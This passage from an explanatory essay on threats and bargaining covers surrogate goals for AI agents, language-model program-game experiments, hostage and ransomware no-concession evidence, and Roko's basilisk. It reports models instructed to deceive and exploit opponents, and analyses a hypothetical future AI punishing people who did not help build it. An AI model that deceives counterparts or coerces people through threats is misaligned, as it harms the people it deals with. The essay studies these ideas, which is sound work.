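The model makes several other strong assumptions. The simulation never errs, and the simulated player can't tell the simulation from reality or hand over fake source code. The simulation also reveals the results of any random choices, which would defeat a target who decides at random whether to give in.

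### Making a failed threat harmless

Neither transparency nor simulation rules out threats, so some researchers have looked for ways to make failed threats less harmful. In 2017, Tobias Baumann proposed giving an AI agent an added "surrogate goal" that its owner doesn't care about. If the agent cares as much about the surrogate goal as about its owner's interests, a threatener can threaten the surrogate goal instead, and only she suffers if she carries out the threat.

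In the earlier example, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and can press a button that destroys his $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself. Suppose an AI agent answers demands on Bob's behalf and gives in nine times out of ten. Bob now gives it a surrogate goal of preventing Alice from burning $500 of her own money. The agent treats her burning the money as being as bad as Bob losing his $10,000, so it also gives in nine times out of ten when she threatens to burn it.

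| | Alice threatens Bob's money | Alice threatens to burn $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's result if the agent gives in | +$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| Alice's result if the agent refuses | −$500 | −$500 |
| Alice's average result | +$850 | +$850 |
| Bob's loss if the agent gives in | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Bob's loss if the agent refuses | $10,000 | $0 |
| Bob's average loss | $1,900 | $900 |

Alice has the same incentive to make either threat. Bob pays her as often as before, but he no longer loses everything in the remaining tenth of cases, which saves him $1,000 on average.

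Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, point out two advantages of surrogate goals over other responses to threats. Bob's surrogate goal doesn't make Alice, who might threaten him, worse off. A policy of never giving in would hurt her, so she has a reason to resist it. Bob also doesn't have to estimate how likely Alice is to threaten him, as he would if he wanted to offer her a fixed sum to leave him alone.

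A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, an idea that Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer formalised in 2022. Such an improvement never leaves anyone worse off and sometimes leaves someone better off. For example, two countries that would go to war over a territory could instead hold a lottery for it, giving each country the same chance of winning as it would have had in the war.

It is hard to show that nobody ends up worse off when we don't know how the original game would have gone. The usual approach assumes that if two games have the same structure and differ only in the names of their actions and the scale of their payoffs, the players will reach corresponding outcomes in both. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this assumption formally. It applies once the games contain no action that is always worse than another. An agent with the surrogate goal sees the two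 columns of Bob's table as the same game, so it should respond to the surrogate threat as it would have responded to the original one.

Such comparisons aren't always possible. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of someone who can let two people play Chicken or give each of them $5. The better choice may depend on how they would play Chicken.

### How a surrogate goal can fail

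Alice has to believe that the agent will respond to both threats in the same way. If she thinks it will give in to the surrogate threat only 80 percent of the time, that threat is worth $700 to her on average, compared with $850 for the original, so she threatens Bob's money instead. She has good reason to be suspicious, because once she is threatening only to burn her own money, refusing costs Bob nothing and he would like his agent to refuse every time. He needs a way to show that it won't. This may be easier if Alice can read the agent's code, but she must also be sure that the agent will run that code.

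The surrogate threat must not be more attractive than the original one either. If Alice had to burn only $100, the threat would be worth $890 to her on average. She might then threaten Bob when she would otherwise have found something better to do, and he would lose $900 instead of nothing. This could happen even if the surrogate costs the same $500, because destroying someone else's money is a crime, and a threatener who fears prosecution may prefer threatening to burn her own.

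Even if both threats are worth the same to Alice, she has no reason to choose the surrogate. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to the original threat. If the agent gives in to it 89 percent of the time, that threat is worth $835 to Alice, so she prefers to threaten to burn her own money. But if she doesn't notice or understand the surrogate goal, she will still threaten Bob's money, and his average loss rises from $1,900 to $1,990.

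Some threateners would insist on the original threat for other reasons. A threatener might hate Bob and want him to suffer. Or she might want to frighten her many other targets, and watching her burn her own money won't frighten people who have no surrogate goal.

### Programs that renegotiate

Oesterheld and Conitzer assumed that the players can't assign probabilities to what their agents will do. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, asked whether players who do assign such probabilities would also choose safe Pareto improvements. They considered programs that can renegotiate, which first work out what would happen if both sides followed their default programs. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise each follows its default.

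In their example, two people want to meet, and each has an AI assistant to arrange the time. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree on a slot, both people get 0. Each assistant may insist on its owner's favourite slot because it expects the other to yield. If both assistants can renegotiate, they can move to the third slot whenever this happens, and each person gets 1 instead of 0.

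DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, players will always be willing to use some program of this kind. They also prove that each player can be sure of at least her lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, meaning those where no player could do better without another doing worse. In the scheduling game, this is 1 for each player. The players don't need to agree in advance on what is fair, but they aren't guaranteed more than this.

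The main assumption is that nobody punishes a player for being willing to renegotiate. Another is that each player treats her beliefs about the other's program as fixed while she compares her own options. These assumptions matter a great deal for threats. In the game between the Baron and the Countess, the efficient outcomes are those in which he keeps silent, so the lowest efficient payoffs are 0 for him and −10 for her. If his policy is to blackmail and hers is to refuse, both lose 100 unless they renegotiate. Renegotiating to 0 and −10 would be much better for both.

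But with renegotiation, the Baron gains 10 if the Countess gives in to his blackmail and loses nothing if she refuses. Without it, he had to be more than 91 percent sure that she would adapt to him for blackmail to be worthwhile. Renegotiation leaves both better off than the conflict it replaces, but a Baron who predicts that she would renegotiate in this way may blackmail her when he would otherwise have left her alone, so it can also make conflict more likely.

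A surrogate goal avoids this problem if it works as intended. If the Countess refused, the Baron would burn something worth 100 to him instead of revealing the affair, so he would still lose 100 but she would lose nothing.

### Experiments with language models

Until recently, almost all work on program games was theoretical. Language models can read and write code, so researchers can now test how they behave in such games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell only to 84 percent when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that made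 random choices.

They then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each copy had one of three instructions: to maximise its own payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to do so using deception where it helped. Each pair played ten matches. In each match, the agents wrote new programs ten times, after seeing the opponent's previous program. They played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which players collect coins on a grid and can take coins that belong to the other player.

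The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but didn't do much better than them. The honest agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two types. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types become more common. In the coin game, the agents that simply maximised their payoff took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

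The last result fits the folk theorem, in that readable programs allowed more than one stable outcome. But Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner didn't include a blackmail game. The programs also read their opponents' code mostly in the first round and later relied more on how the opponent had played, so the agents behaved less like players of a program game over time. In a similar project, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), Lin, Zhu and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite one player's program in response to the other's. They tested this on coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, which offer little opportunity for threats.

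Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) studied threats directly. With help from GPT-4, they wrote 101 scenarios, each with several versions. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory, or it will spend money spreading rumours about his business. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. A third version contains a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The model had to decide whether to give in. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each threat and measured how closely the model's rate of giving in to the surrogate threat matched its original rate for the ordinary one.

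They compared four methods:

- explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt;
- training the model on examples of the desired responses;
- asking the model, in separate conversations, to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat it replaces, and respond to the translation;
- using the same three steps with a model specially trained to translate.

Because the conversations are separate, the model gets no sign that it is responding to a surrogate threat. If it did, it might refuse more often because its owner has nothing to lose, which would make the surrogate goal useless.

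Training matched the original behaviour best, followed closely by the three-step method, and simple prompting did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Training changed them by about 9 points. Simple prompting changed them by a little over 5 points if the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10 if it didn't. GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, so the three-step method had only 55 usable scenarios with that model.

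The experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. In early tests, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made a surrogate goal trivial to implement. Others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues had to adjust the instructions to get a useful range of responses, so the results don't show how a model would respond to threats without those adjustments.

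They also tested only the target. No other agent had to decide whether to make a threat, which threat to make, or whether to believe in the surrogate goal. The substitute was also easy to identify because every scenario came with a matching pair of threats and only two possible answers. A real target might respond to negative advertising with its own campaign, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be.

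## Imperfect prediction and the record of no-concession policies

Kidnappers and hackers can't simulate the people they threaten, and many never check whether a target has a policy of refusing demands. Whether such a policy protects the target depends on how often threateners learn of it and what they do when they don't.

### A threatener who is partly guessing

Two numbers are enough for a rough model. With probability d, the threatener reads the target's policy correctly. She then threatens him if he would pay and leaves him alone if he would refuse. The rest of the time she learns nothing about him and makes the threat with probability b, her base rate. The chances of receiving a threat are then:

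- d + (1 − d)b for a target who would pay;
- (1 − d)b for a target who would refuse.

If d is 0.9 and b is 0.5, a payer receives a threat 95 percent of the time and a refuser 5 percent. The payer gets 19 times as many threats, so refusing is the better policy only if L, the loss from the harm, is less than 19 times c, the loss from paying. For other values, the condition is

L / c < 1 + d / ((1 − d)b)

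With b at one half, the limit changes with d as follows:

| d | Payer's chance of a threat | Refuser's chance of a threat | Refusing is better if L is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | c |
| 50% | 75% | 25% | 3c |
| 75% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 7c |
| 90% | 95% | 5% | 19c |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5% | 199c |
| 99.9% | 99.95% | 0.05% | 1,999c |

The limit stays low for most values of d and then rises steeply, because a refuser suffers only when the threatener fails to predict that he will refuse. Each time she becomes ten times less likely to fail, the harm worth risking grows about tenfold.

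The base rate matters just as much, because refusing can be the better policy even against a less accurate predictor if she rarely threatens people she can't read. With d still at 0.9, the limit is 10c if she threatens everyone she can't read, but 901c if she threatens only one in a hundred of them. In Mechanical Blackmail, where L is 1,000 times c, refusing is the better policy only if d is above 99.8 percent when b is one half, but 91 percent is enough when b is one in a hundred.

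If the threatener can't tell whether a target will pay, she will probably base b on what she expects of people like him, so b rises when most of them pay and falls when most refuse. A threatener who has resolved to ignore her own predictions counts as having a d of zero.

Newcomb's problem requires a much less accurate predictor than Mechanical Blackmail does. Taking one box is the better policy once the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time, since the agent gives up only $1,000 for a better chance of $1,000,000. In Mechanical Blackmail, an agent who refuses risks losing $1,000,000 to avoid paying $1,000, so a blackmailer with a base rate of one half has to be right about 99.9 percent of her targets before refusing is worthwhile. Someone can therefore be confident about taking one box and still doubt that any real blackmailer predicts well enough to make refusing worthwhile.

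### Who sends the threats

The model also describes a mixed population of threateners. If 90% predict every target perfectly and 10% cannot predict at all, the figures are the same as for a single threatener with a d of 0.9. A target who could tell the two groups apart would refuse the perfect predictors and concede to the others, provided that c is less than L. Usually the target can't tell them apart, and the perfect predictors would like to be mistaken for the others.

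So the right response to one threat can depend on threats that other people might have sent. Defenders of LDT illustrate this with a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against this rock, an LDT agent defects, because the rock will cooperate anyway. But suppose only a tenth of the opponents it might meet are such rocks, and the rest cooperate only with players who would cooperate both with them and with the rock. Using the payoffs from earlier (5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection), an agent that exploits the rock averages 1.4 points, and one that always cooperates gets 3. The LDT agent therefore cooperates even with the rock. It would exploit the rock only if more than half of its possible opponents were rocks.

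A target might refuse a threatener who can't predict anyone, if enough good predictors will judge him by how he responds. He might also pay a good predictor, if most letters like hers come from people who would have threatened him anyway. Under FDT, whether he should give in depends on his beliefs about who sends threats and why.

In 2026, a critic who otherwise admired FDT complained that people were quoting it as a rule never to give in to threats. The critic argued that the theory supports refusing only when opponents simulate one's decisions well and act on the results, which real opponents almost never do. The critic cited Iran as the state that comes closest to following the supposed rule. It has endured decades of sanctions and bombing, and many of its richest and most talented citizens have left.

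The critic gave several reasons why refusing hasn't protected Iran. American administrations change every four or eight years, and a new one may convince itself that Iran will give in, so Iran's past refusals lose some of their deterrent value each time. In the model, this lowers d. Iran's stance also came from revolutionary ideology and the memory of the 1953 coup rather than from strategy, and its leaders can hardly make concessions without endangering their position at home. (The coup overthrew Mossadegh, Schelling's example of a man too obstinate to be worth threatening.) Finally, Iran's opponents have real interests in its nuclear programme and its armed allies. They might pressure Iran even if they expected no concessions, so much of what they do isn't a threat in the sense that matters for FDT.

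This is an argument about how to apply the theory, and Iran's troubles aren't evidence for or against the theory itself. If the critic is right about Iran's opponents, d is low and L is enormous, so Fiona would have made some concessions in Iran's place. Nobody knows how a more accommodating Iran would have fared. An admirer of Iran's stance could reply that each concession would have invited another demand.

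### Reputation

A causal decision theorist can also have reason to refuse when paying would lead to further demands. Carl pays in Mechanical Blackmail partly because the story rules out such demands. Suppose instead that Carl is a shopkeeper, and a gang demands $1,000 and will do $5,000 of damage if he refuses. If he pays, the gang will collect $1,000 every month for a year, but if he refuses once, it will do the damage and give up. Paying costs him $12,000 over the year and refusing costs him $5,000, so he refuses. The gang doesn't have to predict his policy for this reasoning to work, because his refusal causes it to leave him alone.

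In general, Carl refuses if L is less than c + R, where R is the extra loss that paying now would bring later. *Factors of extortion scenarios* similarly notes that giving in to a demand for $10,000 may cost the target far more than that if it encourages other people to threaten her. She can also deliberately raise R by announcing publicly that she never pays, because paying would then damage her credibility. But R has to be very large to change his decision in a case like Mechanical Blackmail, where Carl would refuse only if paying $1,000 would lead to more than 999 further demands of the same size.

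Reputation is a weak deterrent when everyone knows which demand will be the last. If the gang's final visit is in December, refusing then can't deter later demands, so Carl pays. The gang can foresee this, so a refusal in November can't change what happens in December, and he pays in November as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to January. Carl's refusal works as a deterrent if nobody knows when the demands will end, or if the gang isn't sure whether he is the sort of person who always refuses. Fiona could refuse even in December, provided that the gang predicts her well and uses that prediction to decide whether to come.

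Governments and companies usually expect more kidnappers and hackers, other criminals may hear how they responded, and they can choose a policy before any particular threat arrives. Under these conditions, CDT, EDT and FDT can all recommend refusing, depending on how much refusal deters threats. The experience of governments and companies can help estimate that effect, but it can't settle whether a target with no reputation to protect and no prior commitment should refuse a threatener who predicted him well.

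### Hostages

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used game theory to ask when a government would want to bind itself in advance never to negotiate with hostage-takers. The government in their model also chooses how much to spend on making hostage-taking harder. *Terrorism and game theory* (2003) lists what such a pledge needs in order to work:

- the kidnappers believe it;
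- neither side lacks relevant information about the other;
- the kidnappers gain only if negotiations succeed;
- the government spends enough on security to stop them taking hostages.

*Terrorism and game theory* treats all four conditions as doubtful in practice. A government can usually go back on its word, for example, unless something like a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty prevents it. Disbelief and ignorance both lower d. Kidnappers who gain even when negotiations fail, because they win publicity or die as martyrs, may predict the policy correctly and still take hostages. And if security stops every attempt, the government never has to keep its pledge, so the last condition alone would account for much of the policy's success.

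The United States has refused to make concessions to terrorist kidnappers since 1973. In a review for the RAND Corporation, *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Jenkins (2018) found that kidnappers may not know about the policy, may not believe it or may not care. Of 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, 18 were by remote tribal groups or individuals who probably didn't understand American policy. Another 118 were by unknown perpetrators. Most of these seem to have been criminal gangs, which don't mind whether the money comes from a government or a family.

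The government has also made its policy unclear. It lets families and companies pay ransoms, and it has accepted concessions that other governments made to free Americans. In the 1980s, it secretly sold arms to Iran in the hope of freeing hostages in Lebanon. Kidnappers there released some hostages while the arms were arriving but also took new ones to trade.

Any effect of the policy is hard to see in the totals. Kidnappers took 78 Americans in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s, 48 in the 2000s and 46 from 2010 to 2016. Over the whole period they took 149 Britons, whose government also refuses concessions, compared with 143 French and 108 German citizens, whose governments reportedly pay. But these are counts, and d affects rates. More Americans than Germans may have lived or worked in places where kidnappers were active.

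The records are also incomplete. The Monkey Cage's *The U.S. believes that kidnapped journalist Austin Tice is still alive* (2018) reports that the international database Jenkins used lists 325 kidnappings by the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group, while detailed Colombian data contain more than 30 times as many. Some countries' laws discourage families from reporting kidnappings. If those countries also ban ransoms, recorded kidnappings could fall while the real number stayed the same, making the ban look more effective than it was.

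Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, offer the strongest evidence that refusing helps. They modeled kidnappings as random events whose average rate can shift at dates estimated from the data, and applied the model to three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries known for making concessions. Successful negotiations by kidnappers led to 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group, and 26 to 57 percent more in 1978–2013.

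If we treat these increases as the difference between how often payers and refusers receive threats, payers receive 1.64 to 1.87 times as many for 2001–2013, and refusing is the better policy only if L is less than about twice c. With b at one half, d would be between 24 and 30 percent. This rough translation may understate the difference between consistent payers and consistent refusers, because neither group of governments was consistent. According to figures Jenkins reports, kidnappers won concessions in about 11 percent of American and 10 percent of British cases in this period, compared with 24 percent for the ten countries known for conceding.

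Other researchers have found no such effect. Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman studied 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001 for New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017). They found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken, and attributed most kidnappings to general instability in places such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen. According to Jenkins's summary, a 2015 West Point study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton also concluded that nationality doesn't seem to influence whom jihadist groups kidnap. Kidnappers often take whoever happens to be within reach, which would make d close to zero.

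These studies conflict partly because they make different comparisons. Brandt and his colleagues followed changes in the rate of kidnapping over time, while the others mostly compared nationalities. With either method, a change in opportunity can look like a response to policy. After 2001, for instance, al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to find than Americans. The number of European hostages there might have risen whatever their governments paid.

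Policy seems to matter more once kidnappers have a hostage. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* reports that eight in ten EU hostages of jihadist groups went free, compared with one in four Americans and one in three Britons. These figures bear on L, but they may exaggerate the harm done by refusing, because jihadists are especially hostile to the United States and sometimes kill hostages for propaganda. However, France has a similar reputation among them, and far more of its hostages have gone free. New America's researchers also found that more French hostages died after France began moving towards refusing concessions in 2010.

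One can combine these figures to estimate whether refusing to pay saves hostages overall. Suppose a country that refuses has 100 people taken and gets 25 back, so it loses 75. If it paid, and kidnappers therefore took 87 percent more people, it would get back about 150 of 187 hostages and lose about 37. Refusing would lose fewer hostages only if paying made kidnappings nearly four times as common. This calculation leaves out the people terrorists kill with the ransom money. Jenkins suggests thinking of a ransom as the number of AK-47s it would buy, and a government that reasons this way may assign a much higher value to c. The calculation also assumes that ransom policy explains the whole difference in how many hostages went free, which it probably doesn't.

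Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is somewhat better than the evidence that refusing deters it. Brazil released 15 prisoners in 1969 in exchange for the American ambassador. Guerrillas then kidnapped other diplomats, winning the release of 40 prisoners for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss. Uruguay's government refused to make concessions, but kidnappings continued there too, partly because the guerrillas wanted publicity. In Argentina, the government refused but companies paid, so kidnappers turned from officials to executives and raised their demands from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had fallen in all three countries. Jenkins attributes this mainly to the governments destroying the groups responsible, often brutally, so the decline doesn't show that either policy worked.

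Liu and Eisner (2024) note in *Beyond Ransom and Political Concessions?* that a vast number of kidnappings lead to no demand. They studied 140 insurgent groups between 1998 and 2012 and found that changes in how groups extracted resources from local people and provided public services predicted changes in kidnapping, perhaps because groups that govern territory use kidnapping to enforce their rule. Refusing concessions can't deter kidnappings that involve no demand, and these add to the threats that both payers and refusers face.

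### Ransomware

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts or steals an organisation's data so that criminals can demand money for restoring it or keeping it secret. The harm has often begun when the demand arrives, but much of it still depends on whether the victim pays. Attacks are far more common than political kidnappings, and cryptocurrency payments leave traces, so there is more evidence about how attackers respond when victims stop paying.

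The share of victims who pay has fallen sharply. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives estimates from Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments:

| Year | Share of victims who paid |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 78.9% |
| 2023 | 72.2% |
| 2024 | 63.8% |
| 2025 | 28.8% |

If attackers had responded to this as the Baron would, attacks should have become rarer. Instead, the number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by 50 percent in 2025. Gangs tend to publish the names of victims who haven't paid, so more refusals could raise this number even if attacks didn't increase, but there is no sign of a large fall in attacks.

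The likely reason is that attacks are cheap. The median payment in 2025 was nearly $60,000. If 28.8 percent of victims pay that much, an attack brings in about $17,000 on average. If an attack costs $5,000 whether or not the victim pays, the attackers make a profit as long as more than about 8 percent of victims pay. The Baron has to stop when more than one target in 11 refuses, but ransomware gangs can carry on when more than two-thirds do. In the model, b can stay close to 1 even after most victims have stopped paying.

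Gangs' total income may not have fallen either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports Chainalysis's view that fewer payments mean more work for less money. But according to SC Media's *Ransomware incidence spike met with plummeting payment rates*, the firm first estimated 2024 payments at $813 million and later raised this to $892 million. Its first estimate for 2025 was about $820 million, 8 percent below the revised 2024 figure but slightly above the original one.

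Estimates of how many victims pay also depend on which victims one counts. In *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company Sophos, 48 percent of organisations whose data had been encrypted paid the ransom. Attackers encrypted data in 56 percent of attacks. If no other victims paid, about 27 percent of all victims did, which is close to Chainalysis's estimate. The match may be a coincidence, but the Sophos and Chainalysis rates could both be right even though they are very different.

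Victims may also refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with deterrence. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to cyberattacks, reports in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) that the share of its clients who paid reached a new low in the second quarter of 2026. Only 15 percent paid when attackers had stolen data without encrypting it. Coveware thinks victims have learned that paying may not help. When police broke up the LockBit gang in 2024, they discovered that it had kept data it had promised to delete. After a reported payment in another case, in June 2026, a second gang turned out to have samples of the same data.

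Carl has a simple reason to refuse if paying does little to prevent a leak. Suppose a leak would cost a company $1,000,000 and the gang wants $150,000. If paying lowers the chance of a leak by only ten percentage points, it saves $100,000 on average, which is less than the gang's price. The company should refuse even if no one will attack it again, and whether or not the gang predicted its response. A lower payment rate therefore doesn't show that more victims have adopted a policy of refusing.

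A legal ban on payment would make the target's policy much easier to predict. In 2021, North Carolina became the first American state to forbid state and local bodies to pay ransoms. Panda Security's *UK Government Leads Global Fight Against Ransomware with Public Sector Payment Ban* reports that attackers hit ten such bodies in the first half of 2022, including cities, school districts and colleges, and that none paid. The rate of attacks has gone up and down since then, so it isn't clear whether the law has deterred any. Estimating its effect on a_refuse would require comparing public bodies in North Carolina with similar ones in states that allow payment, and adjusting for other changes in security and reporting.

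In December 2026, the British government announced a larger test, a ban on ransom payments by public bodies and by operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* says the ban will make these organizations less attractive targets. In an earlier consultation, 60 percent of respondents expected a ban to deter attacks, according to Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy*. The ban still needs legislation, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that the government has given no timetable. Larger companies will also have to report attacks, which should improve the data but could make attacks seem to increase just as the ban begins.

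Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) reports that some participants at an early 2025 workshop thought a ban on ransom payments was unlikely to reduce attacks much, because most attackers take whatever opportunity they find and don't single out Britain. The workshop, held at the British defence think tank RUSI, had 38 participants from industry, insurance, law and government. A gang that breaks into any poorly protected network may not learn that its victim is a British hospital until it is already inside, when the ban can still stop the payment but is too late to prevent the break-in.

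Gangs that choose their victims carefully have more reason to take a ban on ransom payments into account. Coveware describes one, called Silent Ransom, that targets prominent law firms because their files are so sensitive. Its members phone employees while posing as technical support staff, and some have walked into offices to get at the computers. Such a gang could easily find out whether a victim is allowed to pay. But the planned ban doesn't cover private law firms, so it would give the gang no reason to leave them alone, and it might lead gangs that used to attack hospitals to attack law firms instead.

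## Threats from agents one will never meet

In the most extreme case that decision theorists discuss, the target works out for herself that some distant or future agent might punish her for failing to do what it wanted. Unlike a ransomware victim, she receives no demand or other signal from the agent. Such a threat is acausal, meaning that the agent influences her only through her prediction of it.

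### Roko's basilisk

The best-known example comes from LessWrong, a community blog that Yudkowsky founded. Members had been discussing his hope for a superintelligent AI that would work out what humanity would want on reflection, and then pursue it. In a July 2010 post, quoted on the site's wiki page *Roko's basilisk*, a user called Roko argued that a highly moral AI would want to exist as soon as possible. He reasoned that it might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who knew about the risks to humanity's survival but didn't give all their disposable income to reducing them. People who had thought about this argument would be in the most danger, because they were better able to simulate the AI. The argument is named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because it supposedly endangered anyone who read it.

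Rob Bensinger explained in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) that Roko concluded nobody should build an AI of this kind. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would produce a mob with pitchforks instead of donors, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. Many later accounts wrongly presented his argument as an appeal for money.

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and its comments, and banned the topic. His angry reply, which *Roko's basilisk* reproduces, gave two reasons. The idea could give people nightmares, as it apparently already had to someone at his research institute, and thinking about distant blackmailers in enough detail might give them a motive to carry out their threats. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try thinking in such detail knew enough to succeed, and he wasn't sure he did either.

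Yudkowsky later wrote on Reddit that yelling at Roko had been very foolish and that he had never believed the scenario. He said he had deleted the post because some variant of it might be harmful and nobody could benefit from reading any variant. He was writing in retrospect, with his conduct under attack, but his account mostly fits his 2010 comment. He sounded more alarmed in that comment, and wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences a stronger motive to do evil things.

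The ban drew far more attention to the idea than the post had. It lasted several years and had ended by the time Bensinger wrote. Meanwhile, other websites and a 2014 article in *Slate* suggested that many LessWrong members believed in the basilisk. The wiki page disputes this, saying that commenters rejected Roko's argument at the time and that the critics' only evidence was the ban. LessWrong is not a neutral source on this, but the ban also kept its members from explaining their views.

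### What such a threat needs

*Roko's basilisk* explains the reasoning with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives before Bob but knows his source code exactly. She can see that he will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. If she is certain that Bob will exist, she seems to have a reason to leave him the money, even though he has never contacted her.

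For a threat like this to work, several things have to be true:

- the target can predict the threatener well enough for her choice to depend on what it would really do;
- the threatener can model the target well enough to know that her choice depends on its policy;
- the threatener has a reason to spend resources on punishing her after she has made her choice;
- the target is disposed to comply.

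If Bob follows causal decision theory (CDT), he has no reason to punish Alice. By the time he exists, she has already either left the money or not, and punishing her would leave him worse off without changing what she did. Alice can see this in his code, so she ignores him. Schelling's threateners avoided this problem by binding themselves before the target chose, but Bob can't do that because he doesn't exist yet.

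Bob also wouldn't rewrite himself so that he could punish Alice, because a CDT agent rewrites itself only to do better in problems that haven't begun yet, and she has already chosen.

In Mechanical Blackmail, CDT leads the target to give in. It might do the same here if Alice were sure that Bob would punish her for not leaving the money, because leaving it would cause him to spare her. But the threat fails because Bob would not carry it out if he follows CDT.

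Bob might punish Alice for refusing if he follows functional or updateless decision theory (FDT or UDT). If Alice has an accurate model of him, his decision also determines what she predicts, so a policy of punishing people who refuse could be worthwhile because it makes them comply. But if Alice refuses as a policy, as Fiona does, a Bob who adapts to her has no reason to punish her.

### When punishment would pay

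Suppose a future AI gains g if a person helps to create it, and loses k by punishing someone who didn't. Let q_punish be the chance that a person helps if the AI's policy is to punish refusers, and q_spare the chance that she helps if its policy is to leave them alone. The policy of punishing pays only if

(q_punish − q_spare) × g > (1 − q_punish) × k

The left side is what the AI gains from any extra help the policy brings, and the right side is what it loses by punishing the people who refuse anyway.

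Suppose the basilisk story frightens 30 percent of those who hear it into helping. If they would be just as frightened of an AI that would never punish anyone, q_punish and q_spare are both 30 percent, and the left side is zero. The AI gets their help either way, so it would gain nothing by punishing the other 70 percent.

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* (2026), a dissenting post that LessWrong readers received badly, cites the number of people deeply disturbed by the threat as a sign that it could work. But people can be disturbed by the threat without helping to build the AI. Even if their fear did lead them to help, the AI would have a reason to punish refusers only if that fear depended on what the AI would really do, which these people can't find out.

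Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2014, which Raemon's *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023) quotes in full. He argued that an AI able to influence people this way would do best if they believed the threat and it then didn't carry it out. Punishing someone would be worthwhile only if they knew the AI well enough to tell a real threat from a bluff. He thought nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to be blackmailed this way even if they tried.

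A target has no good reason to try to check an extorter's threats, because being able to check them would only give the extorter a reason to carry them out. In a trade, by contrast, both people benefit if each can check that the other will keep the bargain.

A commenter on Raemon's post asked why the AI would need to be so sure of its influence, since it might punish people even if this made them only slightly more likely to help. The formula partly supports this objection. If the AI values a person's help a million times as much as the resources it uses to punish someone, and about 30 percent of people help, the policy is worthwhile if it leads just one more person in every 1.4 million to help. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* adds that the AI could save resources by punishing people in only some of the possible worlds where it exists. So the resources needed for punishment are not enough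 reason to rule it out.

The policy works only if it makes people more likely to help, and it could easily do the opposite. Someone who could foresee that an AI would torture people would have an excellent reason to stop anyone from building it, as Roko concluded. If the policy creates more opponents than helpers, q_punish is lower than q_spare, and punishing isn't worthwhile, however few resources it takes.

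### What nobody has proved

None of this shows that acausal threats are impossible. A policy of refusing removes the incentive to threaten only if the threatener adapts to it, and a threatener might instead fix its own policy and punish every refuser, as the Baron could with the Countess. In a 2010 comment, Yudkowsky called it obvious that one should accept beneficial acausal trades and ignore acausal blackmail, but he admitted that a formal proof would need a better decision theory. According to *Roko's basilisk*, nobody has worked out how to define an equilibrium without blackmail. Nor has anyone proved whether agents that follow logical decision theories would ever give in. In 2014, Yudkowsky mentioned further obstacles that he preferred not to describe, so other people can't give them any weight.

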